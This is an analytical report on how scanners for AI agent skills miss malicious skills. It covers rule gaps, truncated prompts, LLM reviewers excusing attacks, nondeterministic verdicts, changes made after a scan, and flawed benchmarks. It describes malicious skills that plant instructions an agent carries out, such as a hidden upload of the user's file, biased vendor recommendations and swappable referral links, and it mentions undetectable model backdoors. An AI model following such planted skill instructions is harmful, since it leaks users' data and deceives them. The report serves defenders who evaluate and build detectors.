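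Cohen observed in 1984 that a virus uses the same computer services as other programs, and that those services have legitimate uses. By Cohen's definition, even a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker the owner wants, or something the owner knowingly accepts as a trade-off.

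For skills, this dependence on purpose is probably a more serious limit than Rice's theorem. Few attackers need a program as contrived as the one in Cohen's proof, but every registry has skills that send data somewhere and must judge whether the user would want them to. Better analysis of the files helps with that judgement only when the files contain the relevant facts.

### Backdoors in the model itself

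A scan of a skill's folder also doesn't check the model that will read the skill. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can hide some kinds of backdoor in it. A backdoor is a secret way of altering an input so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. This limit differs from Rice's because a search could find the backdoor in principle but would take an infeasible amount of computation.

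The first part of the proof shows that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that people who can only query it cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. The second part covers inspectors who can also read the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it applies to certain simple models whose training relies on random choices, not to the large language models that agents run on.

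## How a scanner comes to miss something

Rice's theorem guarantees that some misses will always be possible, but most misses that researchers have traced have more ordinary causes. A scanner selects the files it will examine, parses them, compares them with its rules, works out what the code does and grades what it finds. Many products then pass the findings to a language model for review. A mistake at any of these steps can let a malicious skill through. A skill can also get past a scan that made no mistake, because its contents changed afterwards or someone uses it in a setting the scanner didn't allow for.

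The spreadsheet skill that sends the user's file to an outside address contains only one harmful sentence. To report it, the scanner has to read that sentence, recognise it as harmful, grade it as serious and keep the finding.

### Six scanners and 1,477 skills

Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence on where misses arise, having read the scanners' reports and logs as well as counting the errors. They tested the four openly published scanners that registries use: ClawHub's own static engine, Cisco's skill-scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. They also tested two that no registry runs: skillscan-security, which relies on fixed rules, and skill-vetter, a skill that tells a coding agent how to review other skills. They ran each scanner that used a language model separately with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4.

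The test set contained 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. Two of the datasets, which included 243 of the malicious skills, came from real registries, and Yang and colleagues checked the labels in those two by hand. Researchers had constructed the malicious skills in the other five. Where the table gives a range, the result depended on the language model.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
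|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static engine | 7.4% | 0% |
| skill-scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner with a language model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| skillscan-security | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-vetter | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

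Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had the best overall result. It caught 93.0% of the malicious skills but missed 62, and it flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. With GPT-5.4, the same scanner caught slightly more malicious skills but flagged 30.8% of the benign ones, so readers need to know which model a scanner uses to know its error rates.

ClawHub's engine never flagged a benign skill, but it caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones (7.4%). About 61 of those came from a single dataset, and it caught nothing on four of the seven datasets. Yang and colleagues counted only its "malicious" verdict as a block, not "suspicious", but this made little difference because the engine had detected the harmful behaviour in only 10 of its 820 misses. The engine is only one of several scanners in the registry's audit, so 7.4% isn't ClawHub's overall catch rate.

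Yang and colleagues sorted 3,178 misses by cause. They counted a skill once for each combination of scanner and model that missed it, so the number of different skills is much smaller. They found that 65 of the misses were labelling errors, from six skills in which they could find no harmful content.

### Files the scanner didn't read

Scanners limit which files they read, because reading everything is slow and a language model accepts only so much text. When skill-scanner uses a model, it puts the skill's contents into a single prompt and leaves out whatever exceeds its limits. In 66 of its misses, neither the rules nor the model reported the harmful part. In 39 of those, the skill's main instructions were too long to include. If the spreadsheet skill had very long instructions, the model might review the script without receiving the sentence about the upload.

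A scanner may also select a file and then fail to parse it, for example because the file uses a newer version of a programming language than the parser supports. This seems to be a rare cause of misses. Yang and colleagues attribute 4 misses to files that a rule-based scanner skipped for their size or could not read as text.

Scans that never finish are easier to overlook, because they don't appear in the error rates. skillscan-security ended in an error, such as a timeout, on 53 skills, and Yang and colleagues left these out of its recall calculation. The counts show that all 53 were malicious. Counting them as misses lowers the scanner's recall from 85.1% to 80.0%. They should count as misses only if the registry publishes skills that it failed to scan.

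But treating every gap as a danger sign causes false alarms. skill-scanner has a rule that grades insufficient coverage as high severity, which is enough to block a skill. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind false alarms and traced 175 of them, about 6%, to warnings of this kind. They recommend that scanners treat an inspection gap as uncertainty, not as evidence of malice.

### No rule that matches

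Even if a scanner reads the file, it needs a rule that matches what the file contains. When Yang and colleagues ran scanners using only their rules, gaps in those rules accounted for 1,120 misses, more than any other cause. Either the scanner had no rule for the behaviour, or its rule didn't match the way the skill's author had written it. For example, a malicious weather skill gave an outsider lasting access to the user's machine, which SkillSpector had a rule for but skill-scanner did not.

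Another 482 misses involved instructions in ordinary language. The spreadsheet skill is of this kind, because its upload step is written as a sentence, not a command. The attacks in OASB, one of the seven datasets, are also mainly in prose. skill-scanner caught 7.5% of OASB's malicious skills with its rules alone and 96.8% with Qwen3.6 added.

A scanner can miss even a well-known pattern. In May 2026, Unit 42 found a skill on ClawHub that followed the same template as more than 300 skills in the ClawHavoc campaign months earlier, but ClawHub's audit gave it a "Pass".

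Similar gaps occur in scanners that don't deal with skills or malware. In *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2024) traced the causes of 350 errors in PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube, three widely used tools that look for programming mistakes in Java. The tools' developers had confirmed and fixed every error, so Cui and colleagues could read each fix to see what had gone wrong. The largest group, 125 errors, involved cases that a rule's author hadn't provided for. Another 101 involved language features or libraries that a rule didn't handle.

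Some misses come from small variations in how programmers write code, even when they aren't trying to hide anything. One PMD rule flagged a fixed value written as 42 but not as (42), because the parentheses changed how the tool represented the program internally. Another rule flagged the condition "a > 8" but not "a > 3 + 5". A third missed a method because it was in a class nested inside another class.

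Of the 350 errors, 270 were false alarms and 80 were misses. This doesn't show that false alarms are more common, because users rarely notice misses and so rarely report them. When Cui and colleagues searched for new errors themselves, by rewriting test programs in equivalent forms, they found 12 misses and 2 false alarms. Their method is probably biased towards misses, since rewriting a program is more likely to stop a rule from matching than to make it match by mistake.

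Writing more rules may work well for a gap such as the one in skill-scanner, but a broader set of rules also matches more harmless software. The two scanners in Yang and colleagues' study that never use a language model show the extremes. ClawHub's engine flags no benign skills but catches very few malicious ones, while skillscan-security catches most malicious skills but also flags half of the benign ones.

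The false alarms show why this happens. About 36% of the findings that Yang and colleagues examined were about access to passwords, access keys or local data, and nearly half of those described normal interactions with a service. One scanner blocked a skill that makes phone calls because the skill sent its access key to the company that had issued it. A rule that ignores the recipient can't distinguish this from theft.

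### Analysis that stops short

Sometimes a scanner has the right rule and can read the file but can't work out what the code does. Cui and colleagues attributed 51 of their 350 errors to faults or limits in the tool's analysis. In 38 of these, the tool had trouble determining what type of data a variable held.

Cui and colleagues also found a clear miss in SonarQube, which has a rule against conditions that are always true or always false. The rule worked when a constant was declared inside the method that used it. When they moved the declaration just outside the method, SonarQube missed the problem because its engine didn't evaluate constants declared there. The developers confirmed the fault and fixed it.

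Developers don't always fix such faults promptly. In another case, SonarQube's developers agreed that their engine had missed a real error but said that fixing it would take too much investment for now. They had designed the engine to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some errors. This seems reasonable for a tool that helps programmers tidy their own code, but it would be harder to defend in a scanner that protects a registry from strangers.

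Combining two kinds of analysis can also leave gaps. SkillSpector assigns some types of attack to its rules and others to its language model, and it instructs the model not to report patterns assigned to the rules. If a rule then fails to match, the model may not report an attack it could have recognised. Yang and colleagues counted 134 SkillSpector misses in which neither part identified the harmful content. The division presumably saves work and avoids duplicate findings, but it removes much of the benefit of a second check.

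### Graded too low to block

A scanner can detect the harmful behaviour and still pass the skill if the finding's grade or the total score is below the blocking threshold. This accounted for 310 misses in the rule-only modes that Yang and colleagues tested, and for 350 in the modes that use a language model. For instance, skillscan-security detected that a test skill designed to upload customer data used the network without declaring it. The scanner graded this as medium, and a single medium finding doesn't block a skill.

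A higher grade would also apply to many harmless skills, because the same rule fires on 48.3% of the malicious skills in the study and 29.3% of the benign ones. On the made-up registry of 1,000 skills, 50 of them malicious, a block based on this rule alone would stop about 24 malicious skills and 278 harmless ones. Many honest authors forget to declare that their skill uses the network, so the medium grade is probably about right for what the rule detects.

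A new rule or a higher grade makes the scanner more likely to block a skill, but gives it no more information about the skill. The spreadsheet skill differs from legitimate skills because it sends the user's file to an address unrelated to summarising spreadsheets. To detect this, a scanner has to take some account of the skill's purpose. Language models can often infer that purpose, which helps explain why every scanner that could run with or without one caught more malicious skills when it used one.

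The low grades for skills may owe more to the scanners' instructions and scoring schemes than to leniency in the language models. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) compared models' recommendations on how urgently to deal with ordinary, known vulnerabilities, and every model set the priority too high more often than too low.

### Dismissed on review

Scanners that use a language model miss things for different reasons from scanners that only use rules. Excluding mislabelled skills and unread files, about 84% of misses in the rule-only modes occurred because the scanner never identified the harmful content. In the modes with a language model, the scanner had identified the harmful content in 64.3% to 90.4% of misses, depending on the product, but then graded it too low or dismissed it.

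SkillSpector's share of about 70% may be somewhat too high. It includes 109 cases in which the rules alone would have blocked the skill but the model's review released it. Yang and colleagues put all of these in one category, although the rules may sometimes have blocked a malicious skill for an unrelated reason.

skill-vetter dismissed or excused the harmful content in 151 of its 177 misses. In 92 of these, it recognised malicious instructions but let them pass because the folder contained no program to carry them out. Unlike a computer that only runs code, an agent can carry out the instructions itself. The upload step in the spreadsheet skill could pass review in this way.

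In another 20 cases, skill-vetter treated the problem as a quality issue. For example, it detected that a skill told the agent to favour one vendor when comparing products, but classed this as dishonest output instead of an attack. In 20 more, it found no direct harm. In the remaining 19, it advised users to fix the problem before installing the skill, but did not block the skill, which still contained the problem.

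AI-Infra-Guard dismissed a relevant finding in 324 of its 412 misses. The most common reason, in 120 cases, was that the problem fell outside its scope. For example, it classed instructions to distort company valuations as a compliance matter. In 29 cases the finding disappeared between stages without explanation.

Language models make the same kind of mistake with ordinary software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 200 warnings that static analysers had raised about Android device drivers, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. Three set-ups that let GPT-5.5 decide which warnings to discard lost between 11 and 18 of the real bugs (27.5% to 45.0%). In the set-up that lost 11, the model had explicit instructions to be careful about discarding real bugs.

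Li and colleagues explain that dismissing a warning is harder than confirming a bug, because a reviewer can confirm a bug by finding one way to trigger it, but has to rule out every way to dismiss a warning correctly. A plausible paragraph of reasoning can't do that. Their tool, EVIDENT, therefore uses the language model only to assemble the code relevant to a warning, and leaves the decision to a static analyser that covers all the values the inputs could take. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT cleared 102 of the 160 false alarms and discarded no real bugs.

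EVIDENT's overall accuracy was lower, at 71.0% against 73.0% to 76.5% for the others, because it kept more false alarms. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked a tool that hides at least a quarter of the real bugs. However, 39 of the 40 bugs came from the same detector, and Li and colleagues don't prove that the assembled code always preserves the bug. The method would also be difficult to apply to a skill written in prose.

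A reviewing model's judgement also depends on what it reads beforehand. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to check C and C++ functions, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version, and supplied notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. When the models were wrongly told that a safety check was present, their detection of real vulnerabilities fell by up to 19 percentage points. Accuracy never fell significantly when they were wrongly told that a check was missing, because they tended to look for the check and find it.

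Liu and Gao also tried having the model verify each note against the code in a separate step. When the notes were falsely reassuring, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, and its gain was not statistically significant. ClawHub's final reviewer, ClawScan, receives other scanners' results along with the skill. If it behaves like the models in Liu and Gao's experiment, a mistaken "clean" from an earlier scanner would do more damage than a mistaken alarm. The experiment covered single functions, though, so this is only a reasonable suspicion about skills.

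### Scanning the same skill three times

A scanner that uses a language model may not give the same answer twice. Yang and colleagues ran four such scanners with Qwen3.6, three times each on the same skills with the same settings, and counted the skills whose verdict changed at least once.

| Scanner | Verdicts that changed, MalWild | Verdicts that changed, OASB |
|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 16.3% | 1.2% |
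| skill-vetter | 33.3% | 2.5% |
| SkillSpector | 57.4% | 34.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 64.3% | 11.2% |

MalWild consists of skills from real registries. It is a hard test because its benign skills look suspicious enough that earlier researchers had labelled them malicious. The malicious skills in OASB are easier to tell from the benign ones, and three of the four scanners were much more consistent on it.

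This instability doesn't show up in the usual measures. The scanners' overall scores barely changed between runs, apparently because new misses in a run were offset by new catches. A steady average is little help to someone deciding whether to install a particular skill. If the skill resembles those in MalWild, AI-Infra-Guard could easily report "clean" in one scan and "do not install" a minute later.

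Part of the cause is the randomness in a language model's output. Even with the randomness turned off, small numerical differences in how the hardware processes requests can change the output. Yang and colleagues cite Cisco's own measurements, in which skill-scanner changed its verdict on 14% of skills over five runs with the randomness turned off. A registry could scan each skill several times and publish how often the verdict was "clean", at several times the cost.

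### Better instructions for the reviewer

Because so many misses came from the model dismissing attacks for poor reasons, Yang and colleagues tried adding two passages to skill-vetter's instructions. The first tells the reviewer not to excuse an attack it has identified on the grounds that the skill contains no code, that the harm comes later or that someone could remove the offending part. The second lists normally innocent actions, such as logging in to a service or installing a well-known package, and tells the reviewer to find evidence of actual harm before blocking.

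They tested the new version on 600 fresh skills from two of the earlier collections, and on SkillSafetyBench, a collection they hadn't used to work out the causes. A combined score for misses and false alarms improved in eight of nine comparisons. The most striking change was with GPT-5.4 on fresh skills from MalSkillBench, where average false alarms fell from 66.3 to 8.7 out of 150 benign skills and misses fell from 10.7 to 6.3 out of 150 malicious ones.

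So a scanner can miss less without raising more false alarms. The trade-off applies when a scanner becomes more or less willing to block on the same evidence, but the new instructions improved how the model judged the evidence.

Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which caught 93.0% of malicious skills in the main test, did much worse on SkillSafetyBench. It missed about 109 of the 154 malicious skills there with the old instructions and about 114 with the new ones. The other two models improved with the new instructions, but even the best result, from GPT-5.4 with those instructions, missed about 32. The 93.0% evidently depends a great deal on which malicious skills are in the test.

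### Changes after the scan

A correct verdict can also go out of date. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of research on skills that change over time, argues that safety depends on a skill's whole life cycle. A weakness may arise when someone publishes, installs or runs the skill, or later combines it with others.

The simplest way for a skill to change after a scan is through a new version. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, found that most changes occur in a small subset of skills closely tied to particular projects. Security-motivated changes rarely reduced the observable risk. A registry therefore shouldn't assume that an update described as a security fix is safer than the version it scanned, and should scan the update like any other.

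Sometimes the skill stays the same but the material it links to changes. Unit 42 describes a skill called money-radar, which offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Whenever a user asked a financial question, the skill fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and told the agent to use the referral links in it. The publisher could change what the agent recommended at any time without editing the skill, so daily rescans like ClawHub's would miss the change if they read only the skill's files.

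Someone else can also take control of a whole skill if a registry only links to it. The installation tools of skills.sh and SkillsDirectory fetch each skill from its GitHub repository. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories whose addresses a stranger could have taken over by registering the former owner's account name. The two registries listed 121 skills that pointed to these repositories. Anyone who installed one after a takeover would have received the new owner's files under the old skill's name.

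Most of the 121 skills had few users. Among those with download figures on skills.sh, the median was 25 downloads, though one skill had 2,032. Holzbauer and colleagues kept the account names reserved so that nobody else could use them, and reported the problem to the registries. They tested only repositories with at least five stars (GitHub's version of a "like"), so there may well have been more such skills.

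A registry can solve this problem by hosting its own copies, as ClawHub does, so that an abandoned GitHub account doesn't change what users download. A registry that prefers not to host files could record the hash of the version it scanned and have its installation tool refuse any other version. Neither measure would have helped with money-radar, because the changing part was never in the folder.

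### A different place of use

Every scan relies on assumptions about where the software will run and what will reach it. If those assumptions are wrong, the scanner can analyse the files correctly and still pass something dangerous.

Li and colleagues describe a bug in an Android audio driver. The code checked that a number was not too large just before using it, so a warning about that use looked like a false alarm. An earlier language-model filter had dismissed the warning, and human reviewers had also overlooked the bug. But the number came from outside the code they were looking at, and it could be negative, which the check didn't prevent. The manufacturer has since fixed the bug.

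With skills, the wrong assumption is often about the agent. AI-Infra-Guard dismissed one prompt injection because it treated the skill's main file as trusted instructions. That trust would be reasonable if the user had written the file, but people mostly install skills written by strangers.

A scanner can also miss risks that arise only when skills are combined. Suppose one skill lets an agent read the user's private notes and another lets it publish posts on a website. Both may be benign and well made, and a scanner that examines one folder at a time could rightly find nothing wrong with either. Together they allow the agent to publish the notes, either by mistake or by following instructions on a web page. A registry can't check for this when it scans a skill, because it has no information about what else each user has installed.

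## How often scanners miss, and why measured rates differ

Researchers measure how often scanners miss things by running them on items whose true status is already known and counting the errors. They have done this for much longer with ordinary source code than with skills, and the scanners have usually done poorly. In 2018, Habib and Pradel reported that three Java bug detectors caught only a small fraction of 594 real bugs. Lipp and colleagues later tested C analysers on 192 real vulnerabilities, and the tools missed 47% to 80%. Li and colleagues found that seven Java tools together missed 70.9% of real vulnerabilities. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reviews this work and adds a much larger test.

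### Vulnerable code and repaired code

Tang and colleagues collected 20,000 cases from 1,116 open-source C and C++ projects, with code dating from 2016 to 2025. Half are snapshots of a project before programmers fixed a known vulnerability, and half are from just after a fix. They ran three widely used static analysers on the code, using three releases of CodeQL, three of Infer and one configuration of Semgrep. A case counted as flagged if the tool raised at least one qualifying warning in the files they scored.

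They report two summary measures. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged cases that really are vulnerable:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Scores range from 0 for a tool that catches nothing to 1 for a perfect tool. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable case gets more warnings than a randomly chosen fixed one, with ties counting as half. A tool whose warnings are unrelated to the vulnerability has an AUROC of about 0.5.

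| Tool and year of release | Vulnerable cases flagged | Fixed cases flagged | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| CodeQL, 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| CodeQL, 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Infer, 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Infer, 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Infer, 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 0.48 | 0.50 |

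Semgrep has the highest F1, at 0.478, but tossing a coin for each case would score about 0.50, and flagging every case would score about 0.67. A tool's F1 can rise just because it flags more cases. CodeQL's F1 more than doubled between the 2021 and 2026 releases, but the newer release flagged 1,376 more fixed cases as well as 1,356 more vulnerable ones. A single rule produced 63% of Semgrep's qualifying findings. It matches any use of memset, a common function that fills a block of memory, and it fired in 3,837 vulnerable cases and 3,932 fixed ones.

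Only Infer's 2024 release flagged vulnerable code clearly more often than fixed code, and the 2026 release no longer did. The comparison between releases is a little uncertain because, when Tang and colleagues had several runs for the same case, they kept the highest-scoring one, and they haven't measured the effect of this choice.

### Limits of the scoring

The table doesn't show how often the tools detected the actual vulnerability, because any qualifying warning in the scored files counted as a detection. In one case from libxml2, a library for reading XML files, Semgrep got credit for 25 warnings, although the fix was for a memory leak in a different file. Eight of the warnings came from a rule about "delete", a C++ command that frees memory, but the program was written in C and used "delete" as a variable name.

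Tang and colleagues manually checked the cases behind the largest drops in score. In those cases, only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 Infer findings included a line that the repair changed. These were extreme cases, so the proportions may not hold for the rest.

The scoring can also make the tools look worse than they are. A warning about fixed code counts as a false alarm even if it identifies another real flaw. For some vulnerable cases, Tang and colleagues scored the files that the previous change had modified, which weren't always the files containing the vulnerability. In 11 of the 20 groups of Semgrep cases they inspected, they had scored the vulnerable and fixed versions on entirely different files. A tool that found the real flaw in such a case would have received no credit.

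The true detection rates could therefore be higher or lower than the table suggests. An AUROC near 0.5 means that, under this scoring, a warning was almost no evidence that the known vulnerability was still there. It doesn't rule out that the tools can tell careless projects from careful ones, because the two versions of a project are nearly identical and a warning unrelated to the fix will usually appear in both.

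Tang and colleagues tested whether a fixed version of a tool performs worse on newer code. After they matched the projects in each pair of years, the 2024 release of CodeQL had a lower average F1 on the later code at every gap from one year to nine. Two of the Infer releases had a higher average F1 at every gap. Because F1 was so weakly related to the real vulnerabilities here, neither trend is good evidence of how well the tools will find new ones.

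### Scans that only look complete

All 20,000 Semgrep runs ended with a "successful" status, including 113 in which Semgrep scanned no files. Of the 19,744 cases that Tang and colleagues scored, 78.96% had at least one warning about a problem during the scan. The most common warning was that Semgrep had parsed a file only partly, and in 3,738 cases at least one rule timed out.

When Semgrep parses code incompletely, a study can easily count an unread file as a miss or, if the file is harmless, as a correct pass. Incomplete parsing doesn't explain why Semgrep failed to separate vulnerable from fixed code, though, since its AUROC was also about 0.50 on the 4,045 cases without parsing warnings. Infer could similarly produce a valid but empty report when it captured no source code. With the 2021 release, the first attempt captured none in 5,347 cases that later ended as successes.

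### One scanner, with recall from 2.5% to 91%

Measured rates for skills vary even more. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Cisco's skill-scanner had a recall of only 2.5% on skills from three collections held out for testing. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) measured the scanner's recall at 15.4% on skills from live marketplaces. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) measured it at 91% on a mixture of public collections.

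| Skills in the test | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MaliciousSkillBench, held-out collections | 21 of 839 (2.5%) | 6 of 545 (1.1%) |
| MaliciousSkillBench, all | 6.4% of 7,505 | 0.8% of 2,235 |
| Live marketplaces | 10 of 65 (15.4%) | 0 of 13 |
| Public collections, default scanner | 73 of 80 (91%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Public collections, with a language model | 68 of 80 (85%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

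Yang and colleagues' figures for the same scanner are just as far apart, at 36.1% with rules alone and up to 95.1% with a language model. Chance can't explain differences this large. The 95% confidence interval is about 83% to 96% for 73 catches out of 80, and about 9% to 26% for 10 out of 65. The false-positive rates are less certain, because a scanner that flags one harmless skill in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

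Some of the spread comes from the rule each study used to call a skill malicious. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert from the default scanner, however minor. They chose this threshold on a separate set of 560 skills. In the test, the median number of alerts was one for both malicious and benign skills, so the rule flagged many of both. Wang and colleagues used Cisco's own rule, which blocks a skill only for a high or critical finding. When they also counted medium findings, recall on the whole benchmark rose from 6.4% to 12.7% and the false-positive rate from 0.8% to 2.5%. They didn't count low findings, which might have raised both rates much further.

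Measured rates also depend on how the scanner is set up. Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only the SKILL.md file, although 7,932 of the 8,414 malicious records they started with were whole packages. The scanner therefore couldn't catch anything harmful in a skill's scripts. They also used an older version of one of its pattern-matching libraries than Cisco specifies. But Etteib and colleagues scored every scanner on the full skill and still measured only 15.4%, so missing scripts can't explain all the low figures.

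Turning on the scanner's language model doesn't have a consistent effect either. It greatly raised recall in Yang and colleagues' tests. Truong-Le and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3:8B, and followed the scanner's own is_safe verdict instead of treating any alert as a detection. With this setup, the scanner caught fewer malicious skills and flagged more benign ones than under the any-alert rule.

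### Where the skills came from

The samples also come from different sources. Of the 839 malicious skills in the held-out collections, 728 came from SkillHarm, whose makers planted harmful content in skills. Truong-Le and colleagues took half of their malicious skills from a collection published by the security company Datadog and half from MalSkillBench, which is a different benchmark from MaliciousSkillBench. Guo and colleagues, who built MalSkillBench, accepted a generated attack only if it behaved as expected when they ran it in a sandbox.

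Most of the gap between Truong-Le and colleagues' result and Wang and colleagues' is probably due to how each group ran Cisco's scanner and read its output, rather than to MalSkillBench being easier for the scanner. Truong-Le and colleagues presumably had a few dozen MalSkillBench skills in their test, and the scanner missed only 7 of all 80 malicious skills. MalSkillBench also supplied about 3,400 of the 7,505 malicious skills in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, where the scanner caught only about 480 in total. Even if all 480 came from MalSkillBench, the scanner would have caught only about one in seven of its skills there.

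Etteib and colleagues' sample has a different bias. They scanned about 135,000 skills with their own detector, Locate-and-Judge, and with a simpler method that used the same language model. Two people then reviewed 359 of the flagged skills, and Etteib and colleagues compared the scanners on part of this set. The sample therefore excluded any malicious skill that only Cisco's scanner would have caught. The marketplaces' own scans may also have already removed the easiest cases, since ClawHub, one of the three marketplaces, blocks skills it judges malicious.

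Locate-and-Judge's results suggest how much the choice of sample can matter. It caught about 52% of the 21 malicious skills in a laboratory test, but 62 of the 65 malicious marketplace skills, or 95%. A detector will naturally do better on a sample it helped to choose, as Locate-and-Judge did with the marketplace skills. The attacks in the two tests also differ, so selection may not be the only reason for the gap.

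### Who decides what is malicious

Labels affect the rates as much as samples do. Two-thirds of Truong-Le and colleagues' benign skills came from a curated public list, and they didn't check these for security problems themselves, so some of the 33 false alarms from Cisco's scanner might be correct. Etteib and colleagues' main precision figure covers only the clearer cases. It leaves out 121 of their 359 skills because the reviewers couldn't agree on them, and another 80 that the reviewers classed as offensive or dual-use tools, such as software for testing a company's defences.

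Wang and colleagues found and removed 34 skills that public sources had labelled both malicious and benign. One, a spreadsheet skill, appears four times in a single collection with identical text, twice under each label. A scanner that reads only the text can't get both labels right, because they probably describe the situation in which the collection's makers tested the skill.

They also didn't accept a skill as benign just because a scan was clean or a marketplace hadn't flagged it. Of 48,217 candidates, they accepted 2,251 records for the main pool, leaving 2,235 distinct skills after they removed duplicates and conflicts. They excluded all 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' ClawHub snapshot from the main benchmark because automated scanners had produced the labels.

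This strictness avoids a circular test. Suppose a scanner misses a malicious skill, and a researcher then labels the skill benign because the scan was clean. The test would count the miss as a correct answer. A better detector that flagged the skill would be marked as raising a false alarm, so it would score lower on that skill than the scanner that missed it.

### Testing on unfamiliar collections

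Wang and colleagues also built some simple detectors to see how well they would work on new skills. The best one counts words and two-word phrases, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and learns from labelled examples which combinations suggest malice. They first tested it the usual way, on a random fifth of the benchmark held out from training. It caught 96.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 9.4% of the benign ones.

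Random splitting makes the test easier than it looks, because skills from the same collection have similar wording and layout, and the detector sees every collection during training. Wang and colleagues therefore retrained it without three of the collections and tested it on those three. Recall hardly changed, at 95.6%, but the detector now flagged 340 of 545 benign skills (62.4%). Recall alone would have overstated how well the detector works on new collections.

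The detector had apparently learned to treat unfamiliar text as malicious. It correctly passed a skill for building websites with Wix after training on the random split, but flagged the same text after training without that skill's collection. Malicious skills outnumbered benign ones by more than three to one in the benchmark, which may have encouraged the detector to flag unfamiliar text. When Wang and colleagues balanced the numbers, the false-positive rate on the held-out collections fell, but only to 43.3%.

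Keeping near-copies of malicious skills out of the test lowered scores much less than testing on the held-out collections did. Wang and colleagues grouped the malicious skills into 4,588 families with similar structure and put each family entirely in either training or testing. The average F1 score across the two classes fell from 0.932 to 0.916, compared with 0.665 on the held-out collections. But those collections differ in several ways at once, so this result doesn't show what caused the larger drop. For example, one has only malicious skills and another is about 96% benign.

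SkillFortify had a recall of 92.6% in Bhardwaj's own test, but it too did much worse on other people's data. On the whole of MaliciousSkillBench, it caught 56.6% of the malicious skills and flagged 45.1% of the benign ones. Its recall was 25.3% on the held-out collections, which included Bhardwaj's benchmark. Without that benchmark, SkillFortify caught 16.7% of the malicious skills and flagged 59.8% of the benign ones.

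On that test, SkillFortify did worse than random guessing because it flagged harmless skills more often than malicious ones. However, nearly all the malicious skills left in the test came from SkillHarm and all the benign ones came from another collection, so the result may partly reflect differences in how the two collections were compiled. SkillFortify also had only the SKILL.md files to analyse. Even so, the results support the suspicion that Bhardwaj's original figure was too favourable.

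### What detectors still catch

Defenders of scanning can reply that removing real threats protects people, whatever the detector's true recall. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 131 malicious skills in live marketplaces and reported them. Of these, 82 were disguised as ordinary tools, and many of the disguised skills tried to steal passwords or keys. Locate-and-Judge uses a small model to pick out the five passages in each skill that draw the most attention (the weight a model gives to each part of a text), and a larger model then judges those passages. Running the larger model on all 135,000 skills cost an estimated $34.

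A detector can also keep false alarms low. Truong-Le and colleagues built one that combines fixed rules, a cautious test run in a sandbox and review by language models. It caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged only 5 of the 60 benign ones. The sandbox made the biggest difference. Given only the skill's contents, the language models caught 54 malicious skills and flagged 21 benign ones. With evidence from the sandbox added, they caught 63 and false alarms fell to 5.

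These results are encouraging, but the detectors may perform differently elsewhere. Truong-Le and colleagues developed their detector on skills from the same three collections they used to test it, and Wang and colleagues' results show that performance can change considerably on unfamiliar collections. Truong-Le and colleagues also didn't test their detector against attackers who adapt to it. For Locate-and-Judge, Etteib and colleagues report that 83% of the flagged skills were malicious, excluding the disputed and dual-use cases. If every disputed case were a false alarm, the figure would be about 47%.

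The reply is strongest for registries, which benefit from every malicious skill they remove. Even a scanner that catches only 10 of 65 malicious skills is worth running if it rarely flags harmless ones. A person deciding whether to install a particular skill needs to know more about the malicious skills the scanner misses.

### Questions to ask about a detection rate

The most useful question is what share of harmless items the tool flagged in the same test at the same threshold. The counts behind the percentages also help, since a rate based on 13 harmless skills is very rough.

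A reader should also find out where the test items came from and who labelled them. A tool's makers may have drawn its rules and its test from the same material, or used the tool to find the malicious examples. If examples were labelled benign because a scanner passed them, the test can't reveal that scanner's misses. For source code, it also matters whether a "detection" means that the tool found the known flaw or only that it raised a warning nearby.

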